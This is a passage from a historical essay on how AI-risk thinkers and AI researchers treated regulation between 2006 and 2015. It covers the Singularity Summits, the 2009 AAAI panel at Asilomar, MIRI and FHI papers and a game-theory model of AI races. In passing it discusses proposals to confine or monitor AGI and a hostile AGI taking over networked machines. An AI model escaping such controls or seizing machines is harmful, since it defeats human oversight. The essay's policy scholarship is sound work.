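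These ideas resembled the two versions of Hibbard's draft law, but Hughes left out the details that Hibbard had tried to supply: how to measure an AI's level, who would issue the licences and what would happen to a company that built a forbidden machine. Hughes also noted that his monitoring system would probably need powerful AI of its own, which humans might not be able to control either.

Bailey, who covered the Summit for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, answered that governments can themselves be "superhuman psychopaths" and that nobody could permanently stop real psychopaths from building AI in secret. He concluded that people should hope the Singularity Institute succeeds first. His worry about governments is reasonable, and a state monopoly on AI would make it worse. But it applies less to licences and inspections, which let a state restrain others without owning the technology.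 His point about secrecy repeated the old argument that someone could build AI in a basement, and he did not consider how much a law might slow that person down.

Bailey also reported a talk by J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who wanted AI developers to publish their source code. Hall repeated an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, that corporations are already superhuman psychopaths yet have not killed everyone. He attributed this partly to transparency, such as the requirement that outsiders audit corporations' books. That requirement comes largely from company and securities law. Hall was arguing for openness, not a regulator, but his example supports regulation at least as well.

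Hughes's talk seems to have been unusual. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, which covers 2006 to 2011, includes no title with the word "government", "regulation" or "policy", and "law" appears only in references to Asimov's laws of robotics and Moore's law of computer chips. Titles are a poor guide to content, since Hughes's did not suggest that he would discuss licences. Even so, the list has several talks on investment and many on the brain and longevity, but only a few that look close to public policy, such as one in 2008 on how society might react to the singularity and another on unemployment caused by robots.

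The Summits mattered more for the people they brought together. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The speakers in 2011 included Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark, who later helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. Its president in 2008 was Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 participants, including both chairs, and divides them into three groups:

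- pace, concerns, control and guidelines, under David McAllester;
- the nature and timing of disruptive advances, under Milind Tambe;
- ethical and legal challenges, under David Waltz.

The members talked by phone and email for several months and then met privately at Asilomar, a conference centre on Monterey Bay, on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI names 19 of them in its photograph of the meeting. Six panellists joined the chairs to present highlights at a large AI conference in Pasadena that July, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

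The list includes many of the leading academic researchers of the day, among them Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Barbara Grosz, but nobody from the Singularity Institute. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, pointed out that nobody from the "machine ethics community" was at the meeting either. They had some reason to feel left out, since they had just published a book on building moral reasoning into machines and Wallach had spoken at the 2007 Summit.

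Horvitz asked the panel to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines and whether to write guidelines for research. He also asked it to consider "policies that might constrain or bias the behaviors" of autonomous systems. This could mean regulation, but in AI research a "policy" is also the rule by which a machine chooses its actions, and the panel's terms of reference did not specify who would create the policies. In their report, the chairs discussed policies only in the engineering sense, comparing research on controlling machines' behaviour with Asimov's laws of robotics.

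The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) made the meeting sound more dramatic by describing it as a debate about whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control. Horvitz told the newspaper that some research might, for instance, take place in a high-security laboratory. The report he and Selman published a month later includes no such measure.

### Which fears the panel kept and which it gave away

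*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) is an interim report organised around the three groups, but it also sorts the concerns by who held them.

| Concern | Whose concern it was, in the chairs' account | What the panel suggested |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings utopia or catastrophe | The public, novelists, film-makers and futurists such as Kurzweil | Tell people that it is unlikely |
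| An intelligence explosion | Futurists and science-fiction authors | General scepticism; some members wanted a better definition and technical study |
| Complex systems behave unexpectedly | AI researchers | Research on checking what systems can do |
| Loss of privacy | AI researchers | AI methods that protect privacy |
| Criminals or hostile governments use AI | AI researchers | Vigilance and research on security |
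| An autonomous system causes costly harm | AI researchers, with help from legal scholars | Study of liability and of whether existing law is adequate |
| Machines imitate feelings they lack | AI researchers, with help from ethicists and psychologists | More research |

The first two rows look like what Gieryn called expulsion. The chairs described people who expected radical outcomes mostly as outsiders who had learned from films and novels, and contrasted them with a "panel of experts". They recommended explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable, and directing public attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Horvitz had been blunter in the newspaper, where he said that technologists were "replacing religion" and compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief that Christ will carry believers up to heaven.

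The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, made this easier by leaving I. J. Good out of their report. The terms of reference traced the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. The report discussed the same idea, but the only people it named in connection with radical ideas were Kurzweil and Asimov. Horvitz and Selman may simply have wanted to be brief, but a reader would not have learned that the idea had a respectable origin.

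They also described AI differently depending on the subject, much as Tyndall had done with Victorian science. When they wrote about benefits, they said AI was at the front of a revolution and had already brought efficiencies that people could not have imagined twenty years before. When they wrote about danger, they described "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and said AI scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. Both descriptions could be true, because a technology can be very useful long before it approaches human ability, but they used each one where it was most convenient.

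The disagreement between experts and outsiders also existed within the panel. McAllester, who led the group on pace and control, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would certainly come eventually. In *The Singularity*, Fortnow (2009) disagreed but set out McAllester's argument. McAllester expected people to notice first that they could converse easily with computers, starting with automated help that was actually helpful. Later a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same. The prediction about conversation has since come true. The chairs wrote that the panel was sceptical "overall", which allows for dissent, but they did not mention that one of the dissenters had led the group whose scepticism they were reporting.

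Boundary-work explains less about the rest of the table. The researchers accepted some unwelcome problems as their own, including AI-assisted crime, of which they had no evidence yet. A group that only wanted to protect its reputation could have left that out. Mitchell told the *Times* that he had arrived very optimistic and thought Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to speak out about these issues, particularly how much personal data companies and others were collecting.

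The panel was cautious about law and said very little about it. The third group considered whether existing legal frameworks would still work when machines made or advised on decisions about medical treatment or weapons. Its example was liability, or who pays when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw. Liability law can make companies more careful, but it usually applies after the harm, and it is useless after a catastrophe that leaves no one to sue. The chairs recommended no new law, agency or licence, and no study of whether AI needed one. The only governments they mentioned as actors were hostile ones that might misuse the technology.

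The panel therefore had the recognised expertise that the Singularity Institute lacked, but it had no more of a policy enterprise, in Haas's sense, than the institute did. It addressed its advice to researchers, research funders and the public.

### The model of 1975

The chairs wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also for its history. In 1974 leading biologists had asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. More than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers met at Asilomar in February 1975, according to *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009). They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments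 should wait. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Congress considered several bills on the research over the next two years and passed none.

Scientists often remember the 1975 Asilomar meeting as a success for self-regulation. The biologists announced a possible danger before anyone else did and accepted limits on their own work, which gave legislators less reason to impose limits. The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, and concentrated on laboratory safety, where biologists' authority was hardest to dispute. Paul Berg, who had organised the meeting, recommended acting early again in 2009, telling the *Times* that scientists should engage the public before the two sides became entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food.

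Yet the government was involved in 1975 too. Fredrickson (1991), who as director of the NIH had to turn the conference's conclusions into rules, remembered it in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* as "both exciting and confusing". The resulting NIH guidelines, which Foresight later took as its model, bound anyone with NIH money. In 2009 no single funder had the same power over AI, and much of the important work was already moving into companies such as Microsoft and Google.

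Horvitz and Selman warned against taking the comparison too far. They hoped to write something as crisp and readable as the biologists' report, but "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had stopped some of their work because of a sudden new ability, whereas AI was advancing slowly. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, at a time when Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* was about to become a film.

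They did not spell out a larger difference. The biologists told the public that there might be a danger and stopped work until they had rules, while the AI researchers proposed telling the public that the most extreme danger was unlikely, and did not stop any work. If the 1975 model keeps governments from intervening, it does so partly because scientists give something up in return. The AI panel offered further research, which its members presumably wanted to do anyway.

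This does not show that the panel set out to prevent regulation, since hardly anyone in government was proposing to regulate AI in 2009. That motive is easier to see five years later in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), which described a long-term programme at Stanford that grew out of the panel. Horvitz asked whether anxiety about losing control of machines might slow or shut down important research. He expected missed opportunities to keep mattering more than the harms some people feared, because delays in using AI in medicine and transport lead to deaths. But he also made loss of control a subject for study, and he asked which laws and regulations might need revision, a broader question than the panel's interest in liability.

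MIRI, which had argued against regulation in 2001, also took the precedent seriously and by 2015 was studying how the biologists had restrained themselves. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), it wanted to check whether the familiar story of farsighted scientists was true and to learn what it might teach people worried about AI. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, devoted the first part of the resulting study to how closely the biologists' situation resembled preparations for AI safety at the time.

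### Whether the panel judged the evidence fairly

Much of the panel's scepticism was reasonable in 2009. According to Campbell, the members agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle. They doubted there would be an intelligence explosion in the foreseeable future because they knew of no project likely to produce a system able to improve itself. Most AI programs could do only one narrow task. Robots could barely recognise the objects in front of them, and most researchers had lost interest in the neural networks that later transformed the field. Kurzweil had arrived at his confident dates largely by extending trends in computer hardware, and the panel could fairly ask how faster chips would produce intelligence.

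Some of its less spectacular warnings also proved accurate. The panellists worried about criminals using synthetic speech to impersonate people, and about malicious software that analysed its victims' messages and then copied their behaviour. Fraudsters now clone voices and use AI to write messages tailored to each victim.

Even Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of the singularity, agreed with parts of the report in comments that appeared in a 2012 reprint, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). He thought that better tools for collaboration between people and machines, which the panel had recommended, were the most important way to bring about a good outcome. He saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

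The advice to reassure the public is harder to defend. Campbell reported that the panellists' estimates for human-level AI ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. The shortest estimate pointed to 2029, the year by which Kurzweil expected a computer to pass for human in conversation. Experts who disagree by a factor of fifty don't know when something will happen, which is different from knowing that it probably won't. The chairs also reported that some members wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and better understand how likely it was. If that work was still needed, it was too early to campaign to convince the public that the likelihood was low.

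Itamar Arel, an AI researcher who had spoken at the 2009 Summit, made a similar criticism in the reprint. He thought the report reflected researchers' disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He suggested assuming that human-level AI was plausible and asking what would follow, including how to keep it from hostile groups and "effectively enforce policies" to do so. Arel also called deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, a promising approach. In the year the reprint appeared, such a network won the image-recognition competition that changed many researchers' minds.

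Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, criticized the panel on different grounds. He quoted its advice on reassuring the public and accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that humans would keep control of their machines, but he worried about which humans would have that control. He argued that machines that obeyed their owners could still cause mass unemployment, destroy privacy and give dictators unbeatable robot armies, and he wanted regulations, treaties and a public debate about these dangers. On this view, the panel could have been right about the intelligence explosion and still wrong to say so little about government.

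At FLI's Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, Selman explained how his colleagues' opinions had changed. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he said the general feeling in 2009 had been that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

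He thought the main cause was that machines were beginning to see and hear after more than fifty years of failure. Researchers had developed methods for planning, reasoning and decision-making on the assumption that something else would supply information about the machine's surroundings. Stanley, the car Thrun had presented at the first Summit as an example of the best in AI, had driven more or less "blind", according to Selman. Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to all these existing methods.

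The neural networks responsible were based on ideas from the mid-1980s, which had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman admitted that researchers had not predicted this. He counted it as evidence for a view he credited to Moravec, that progress in AI depends mainly on hardware. He also mentioned that companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu had taken a commercial interest on a scale the field had never seen.

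Selman's change of mind is good evidence that the panel's scepticism was sincere. He revised his causal beliefs in response to evidence, which fits Haas's idea of an epistemic community better than that of an interest group, and he did so in front of some of the people whose warnings his colleagues had found exaggerated. But it also counts against the panel's confidence, because the outsiders who extrapolated from hardware turned out to be closer to the truth about what AI needed, even though their theory was cruder than the experts'.

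Selman's views on remedies changed less. He saw no consensus among researchers on what to do, and thought the biologists had faced an easier problem because their experiments posed an immediate risk that physical containment could reduce. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but he thought it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomous systems that driverless cars would need. He found it more promising to build safeguards into the machines, either provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI programs to monitor them.

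## Regulation in the research papers of Oxford, MIRI and their circle, 2008–2014

The AAAI panel left out the people most worried about an intelligence explosion. Around the same time, those people were moving their arguments from email lists into academic books, technical reports and journals, which changed how they wrote about governments. They could dismiss regulation in one line of an email, but when they reviewed the possible responses to AI risk, they had to explain what was wrong with it, and a few decided they were in favour of it.

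### One actor, a majority or everyone

One of the two draft chapters that Hibbard criticised on SL4 in June 2006 was about the risks of AI. Yudkowsky (2006) finished a new draft by the end of August, and the chapter came out in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković.

Yudkowsky divided strategies for reducing global risks into three kinds, according to how many people had to cooperate. A unanimous strategy, such as relinquishing AI, fails if one capable group refuses. A majoritarian strategy, such as passing a law, needs the support of most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's countries. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place.

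He dismissed unanimous strategies as unworkable. He thought majoritarian ones sometimes succeeded, but only after decades of work and with some luck. He warned that history books cover the few movements that had an effect and leave out the rest. He told anyone unwilling to devote a whole life to such a campaign "don't bother". He thought a hundred million dollars was hard to raise, but still much easier to get than a global political change.

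In "Creating Friendly AI", Yudkowsky had mentioned the need for a majority but mainly argued that regulation would do harm. Here he mainly argued that it would take too long and cost too much. The newer argument is stronger in one way, because it does not assume that legislators are foolish. But it compares only the costs of the two strategies. A hundred million dollars would be well spent if it produced a Friendly AI, but Yudkowsky did not know whether it would.

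He also described circumstances in which a law would help. If the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from an unfriendly minority, it would be enough for most developers to behave well. Legislators could then require researchers to disclose their plans for Friendliness or penalise those whose AIs did damage. As in his 2003 challenge to Hibbard, he accepted that an imperfect law might be enough. However, he doubted the first condition because he still thought one AI might improve itself very quickly. His case against regulation therefore depended more on a hard takeoff than it had in 2001.

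### Doubts about treaties and a proposal for public money

In the Singularity Institute's next general statement, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) discussed treaties in one sentence. They mentioned Joy's call for worldwide restrictions and replied that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it. They gave this as a reason for the institute to concentrate on Friendly AI.

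They were still interested in what states might do. The research they hoped to start included methods for international cooperation on AI and for avoiding an arms race that the least careful competitor might win. One of them, Carl Shulman, had given a talk on arms control the year before. According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, he and Stuart Armstrong of FHI argued that AI might be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual.

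John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, was less worried about AI than the institute was, but he wanted the government to do more. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) called the fear of extinction overblown. He argued that a machine that had not evolved by natural selection would not necessarily want power, and that programmers could correct a machine's indifference to people by making it take account of human values.

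McGinnis opposed regulation because of military competition and the difficulty of checking compliance. He argued that if the United States gave up AI, rogue states would have more reason to develop it. He expected a treaty to run into the same trouble that nuclear disarmament had with Iran and North Korea. He thought compliance would be harder to inspect than with nuclear weapons, because there were many routes to AI and a researcher could work in a garage. He also rejected Joy's idea of an oath for scientists, because he thought many would refuse to take it and those who did could not tell in advance which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI.

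Instead he proposed grants like those of the National Institutes of Health. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that promised both progress in AI and suitable safeguards. He doubted that a prize would work, because officials did not know enough to define a friendly AI or even a useful step towards one. The programme would begin cheaply and expand if it produced results. In a footnote he contrasted his proposal with the view of the Singularity Institute, which he understood to want a hands-off government.

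His proposal undermines part of his case against regulation. If a panel of scientists can judge a project's safeguards before funding it, the panel could also judge them before licensing it. Grants are easier to administer than licences because applicants volunteer, but grants have no effect on a company or an army that can pay for its own research.

### Review boards

In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox proposed review boards that could block AI research, modeled on the ethics boards that already reviewed medical and social research at universities. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a board would look for research that might lead to AGI. It could supervise such research, limit its funding, or ban it partly or completely, and it would encourage work on safety.

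This is only a partial counterexample to Gieryn's defence of autonomy, because the boards would have encouraged safety work like Yampolskiy's and mostly limited other people.

The model was also weak in practice, because American ethics boards and the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA both get much of their authority from conditions on federal research money, which the big AI companies did not need.

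### Differential technological development

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, Bostrom had already recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. This principle is known as differential technological development. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted faster work on vaccines and sensors and slower work on biological weapons. The order of inventions matters even if all of them will arrive eventually, because a defence is most useful if it exists before the attack.

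Yudkowsky's selective support covered only speeding up research. Bostrom's idea also included slowing it down, which usually requires someone with power over other people's research, such as a funder or a government. In principle, then, regulation could help carry out Bostrom's idea.

Muehlhauser and Salamon of the Singularity Institute reformulated differential technological development as "differential intellectual progress", which meant that knowledge about AI safety should advance faster than knowledge about building powerful AI. Funding safety research was the easier part to put into practice, because a charity could do it without asking a government to restrain anyone. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of strategy posts on LessWrong, lists differential technological development as one option alongside forming a Friendly AI team and studying ways to confine an AGI.

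The principle also gives little guidance when nobody knows which technologies are dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that better communication networks might give a hostile AGI more machines to take over, or might be harder to attack. People who disagreed about whether to develop AGI early could also both claim to be following Bostrom's advice. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued for developing it while hardware was primitive enough to keep progress slow, but others thought that any progress towards AGI was dangerous until somebody had solved the philosophical problems of safety.

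### The survey of responses to AGI risk

Kaj Sotala, of MIRI, and Yampolskiy reviewed all these proposals and many more. Their survey began as a MIRI technical report in 2013 and appeared in the physics journal *Physica Scripta* at the end of 2014, in the volume for 2015. It is 33 pages long, with more than 300 references, and contains the fullest discussion of regulation that anyone connected with MIRI had published by then.

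They cited Hibbard and Hughes among those who had called for regulation in general terms. Others had been more specific. Richard Posner, an American judge, suggested a federal board to review dangerous scientific projects and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson had made what they considered perhaps the most detailed proposal, a treaty under which experts would decide when there was reasonable concern about AGI or another technology, and states would then have to regulate or suspend the research. Wilson also proposed ethical oversight of researchers, monitoring for abuse, and supervision of scientific publications.

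| Option | What it would involve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Experts screen research and restrict or ban dangerous projects | No clear line separates AGI from other AI |
| Treaty | States regulate or suspend research when experts are concerned | One country that refuses could cause a catastrophe |
| Public funding | The state pays for research on safe AGI | Safe projects do not stop unsafe ones |
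| Differential development | Boards and funders favour safety over capability | Nobody knows what to speed up or slow down |
| Mass surveillance | States watch for secret projects, perhaps using AI | Ethical problems and political resistance |
| Ban on AGI | States outlaw the research, for good or for a time | No comparable technology has been given up for good |
| Limits on hardware | States restrict chips or the factories that make them | Many of the same problems as regulation, but worse |

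Sotala and Yampolskiy treated the last two rows as relinquishment and did not consider them viable. The rejected group included one of the more practical ideas, regulating chip factories. The writer Gwern Branwen had noted that progress in computing depends on a few very expensive chip factories, which nobody could build in secret and which governments could easily regulate. Hibbard had made a similar point in 2003. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported Branwen's argument without answering it directly, but they mentioned that Anthony Berglas, who had wanted to outlaw more powerful processors, no longer thought that would work.

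They also had many objections to the other options. One was that limits on research might encourage rivals to hurry, because AGI could bring a country a large military and economic advantage. The economist James Miller feared that a country losing the race might start a nuclear war to stop the winner. Goertzel and Pitt thought that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI evident to politicians and the public. They thought human-level AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty. Other objections were that lobbyists would try to shape any law, and that developers who thought the danger imaginary might obey the letter of the rules but defeat their purpose.

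Sotala and Yampolskiy were less persuaded by the argument, made by both McGinnis and Miller, that AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. They replied that advanced research tends to need major investment, which fairly ordinary monitoring might detect. The growth of huge AI data centres has since supported their view.

Despite these objections, they listed regulation among the five most promising medium-term proposals. The other four were merging with machines, confining an AGI, building an AGI that only answers questions, and giving an AGI motives that make it easier to control. They were "generally supportive of regulation" because many technologies had already been successfully regulated internationally, and because an arms race to build AGI seemed one of the worst things that could happen.

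The first reason is evidence that regulation can work, although Sotala and Yampolskiy named no examples there, and elsewhere they argued that ozone-depleting chemicals were a poor comparison because substitutes existed. The second shows only why someone would want regulation to work. The rest of the survey suggests a further reason, which is that regulation is one of the few medium-term proposals aimed at careless teams. Confinement and the other design proposals help careful teams but do not stop careless ones, and Sotala and Yampolskiy insisted that any full solution had to ensure that nearly all AGIs were safe or unable to do much harm.

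Their support was lukewarm, however. They concluded only that regulation could "somewhat" reduce the risk and that practical obstacles might make it infeasible. They agreed with those who wanted more funding for research into safe AGI as the primary solution. Even so, a MIRI researcher now publicly favoured regulating AGI, which the institute had opposed in 2001.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page FHI report, had already mathematically modelled the arms race that worried them, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

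Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ. It chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

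Suppose that there are *n* teams and that none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

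*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

If two teams, with μ and *e* both equal to 1, begin with complete safety and one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. This adds about 0.01 to its expected utility, while the extra risk subtracts only about 0.005. The other team has the same incentive. They reach equilibrium at a safety level of 0.5, where a further cut would bring no net gain and the probability of disaster is 50%.

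More teams make the outcome worse, and less enmity makes it better. With μ still at 1, the formula gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 0% |
| Five | 80% | 60% |

Information can also increase the risk. If the two teams with enmity 1 knew their own capabilities, or each other's, the probability of disaster would rise from 50% to about 67%. When everyone's capability is public, for example, a leader with a close rival knows that it could lose its lead by taking many precautions.

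Armstrong and colleagues suggested that nations and groups could build trust, share technology, merge their projects or agree on common aims. A merger helps by reducing both the number of teams and the enmity between them. They also mentioned agreements that would let teams take more precautions than they would under competition.

Their model contains a better argument for such agreements than they spelled out. When two teams have enmity 1, both cut safety by the same amount, so each still wins half the time. Each team's expected value is 0.25, the half chance of winning multiplied by the half chance that its AI works. If an enforced rule required complete safety, each would expect 0.5. Both teams would benefit from a rule that neither would follow alone. This is a standard economic argument for regulation, and it does not require officials to understand AI better than researchers do.

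It does require them to measure safety, which Yudkowsky had thought impossible in 2001. Inspectors might also learn how capable each team was, and publishing that information could make the race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The percentages assume a race with a single winner whose AI transforms the world, and are not forecasts. A slow takeoff would weaken that assumption.

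### Muehlhauser's inquiries into elites and policymakers

A rule of this kind needs competent governments to agree on it. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, tried to find out whether they would be competent enough. In his LessWrong post *Elites and AI stated opinions*, he asked whether the world's elites would handle the creation of AI well. His own answer was "probably not", but he thought the question deserved more work.

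With the help of two interns, Muehlhauser collected other people's opinions on how elites would behave. Yudkowsky, the cryptographer Wei Dai and Miller were pessimistic. Anna Salamon, the researcher Paul Christiano and Jonah Sinick, who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, were more hopeful. Muehlhauser warned that the sample did not represent any group and was not strong evidence of what elites would do, but it does show that the circle had no settled view of elites.

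One commenter proposed putting AI under a "boring government department staffed with PhDs" and wondered how hard it would be for a few LessWrong users to get jobs in another one. Haas had described experts gaining lasting influence in much this way.

Muehlhauser then asked Sinick to study how policymakers had handled comparable problems. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reported the first results. They looked for threats that resembled AGI in six ways:

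- the threat might arrive at an unpredictable time;
- the world had little experience of it;
- a good outcome might require difficult global coordination;
- it might need careful work well in advance;
- policymakers had strong personal reasons to solve it;
- failure would be a global disaster and success a global benefit.

They thought climate change was a poor match, partly because it would mainly hurt poor people in poor countries, so policymakers had less personal reason to prevent it. The 2008 financial crisis was a closer match because it harmed many powerful people, yet those people had failed to foresee it and coordinate to prevent it. Some had ignored warnings about unlikely but severe losses, and some of the risks were no agency's responsibility. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would deal successfully with AI.

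This is weak evidence, as MIRI said at the time. Sinick's account of the crisis relied on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, who counted lax regulation among the causes. The case is therefore a reason to expect governments to regulate a dangerous industry too little, not a reason for them to leave it alone.

The most encouraging case, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, got less attention. MIRI thought policymakers might have solved this problem surprisingly quickly, but Sinick summarised only the first hundred pages of a book about it. The case was also one of Haas's main examples of experts shaping a treaty, and a fuller study might have shown what those experts did right. But MIRI's stated purpose was to decide how much effort to put into AGI risk compared with other concerns, so it was not mainly looking for advice on influencing governments.

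### How much effort went into policy

By then MIRI had chosen to concentrate instead on its own research into making AI friendly. On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed their plans with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic). In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be making AI friendly on its own and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He wanted to find people who could identify the theoretical problems, raise enough money to pay them, and hold research workshops.

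Muehlhauser had moved his own focus from strategy to technical research at the beginning of 2013. He thought nobody else would do the technical work, that it attracted more brilliant people and academic interest, and that some strategic insights required trying to design a Friendly AI. He added that other groups, including FHI, were now doing strategy research. When he and Yudkowsky described MIRI's activities at the start of the meeting, they mentioned workshops, outreach, fundraising and papers, but no work on legislation or with governments. MIRI gave strategy research a lower priority in the same year that it published its study of policymakers.

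FHI did more work on strategy, but much of it was theoretical. *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports* lists the racing model alongside reports by Armstrong on probability and on the game theory of identical agents. But in September 2014, FHI and other groups addressed governments in a short policy brief, *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, which covered AI along with synthetic biology and geoengineering.

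Some of the wider circle also ranked politics below research. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay for people deciding where to donate, suggests that research like MIRI's probably had a higher expected value than promoting international cooperation. For donors who did not want to fund MIRI, it recommends supporting international cooperation.

These papers show that not everyone in the field opposed regulation. Yampolskiy and Fox would have let boards ban research, Sotala supported regulation while working at MIRI, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman recommended agreements between competitors. But supporting regulation in a paper required little commitment, and MIRI's priorities in 2013 followed the local strategy in Yudkowsky's chapter. In Haas's terms, the circle had begun to produce ideas that officials could use but was not yet working together to get them adopted.

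That may not have reflected hostility to government. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation of AGI was unlikely in the near future because most academics did not consider AGI a serious threat, and they cited the AAAI panel as evidence. They also thought rules might fail without the support of people working in the field. On that view, anyone who wanted a law would first have to persuade AI researchers that there was a danger.

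## The Future of Life Institute's two open letters of 2015

At the start of 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried to change the minds of academics who did not take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had founded the institute the year before with Tallinn and three others. In January FLI published an open letter supporting research on keeping AI safe and useful, which contained no request to any government. In July it published another, supporting a ban on some autonomous weapons. Musk, Tallinn, Hassabis and the physicist Stephen Hawking signed both, so the letters did not simply come from two groups with different politics.

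### The Puerto Rico conference

The January letter came out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. Eleven people sat on the scientific organising committee, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Nine worked in AI, including the three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel. The other two were Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Five of the eleven worked for Google or Microsoft. The committee had no lawyer and nobody from MIRI or FHI, although Bostrom, Yudkowsky and several of their colleagues attended the conference, as did Bill Hibbard.

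FLI kept the press out and did not announce the conference until it was over, which it said would make discussion more candid. The usual Chatham House rule lets participants repeat what they heard without saying who said it. FLI described a stricter version, under which nobody's talk or remarks would become public without that person's permission. Most speakers later posted their talks.

FLI's programme credits "funding and organizational support" to Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute Tallinn had co-founded. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) thanks Tallinn for paying for the conference "single handedly", so the other two presumably helped to organise it.

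Law was a small part of the programme. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave one of the four opening talks. Four sessions of about three hours each followed, on the economy, the arrival of human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The law and ethics session came last, on the Monday morning.

The organisers' opening question for that session was how legislation could "best protect the AI industry and consumers". As an example, they said that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, the manufacturers would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. The problem is real, because the families of people who die can sue, while the people whom the cars save never find out. But the example treats the law mainly as a threat to a useful product. The organisers also asked about criminal uses of AI and about military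 and financial systems. David Vladeck, who had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, was one of the speakers, and Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, sat on the panel.

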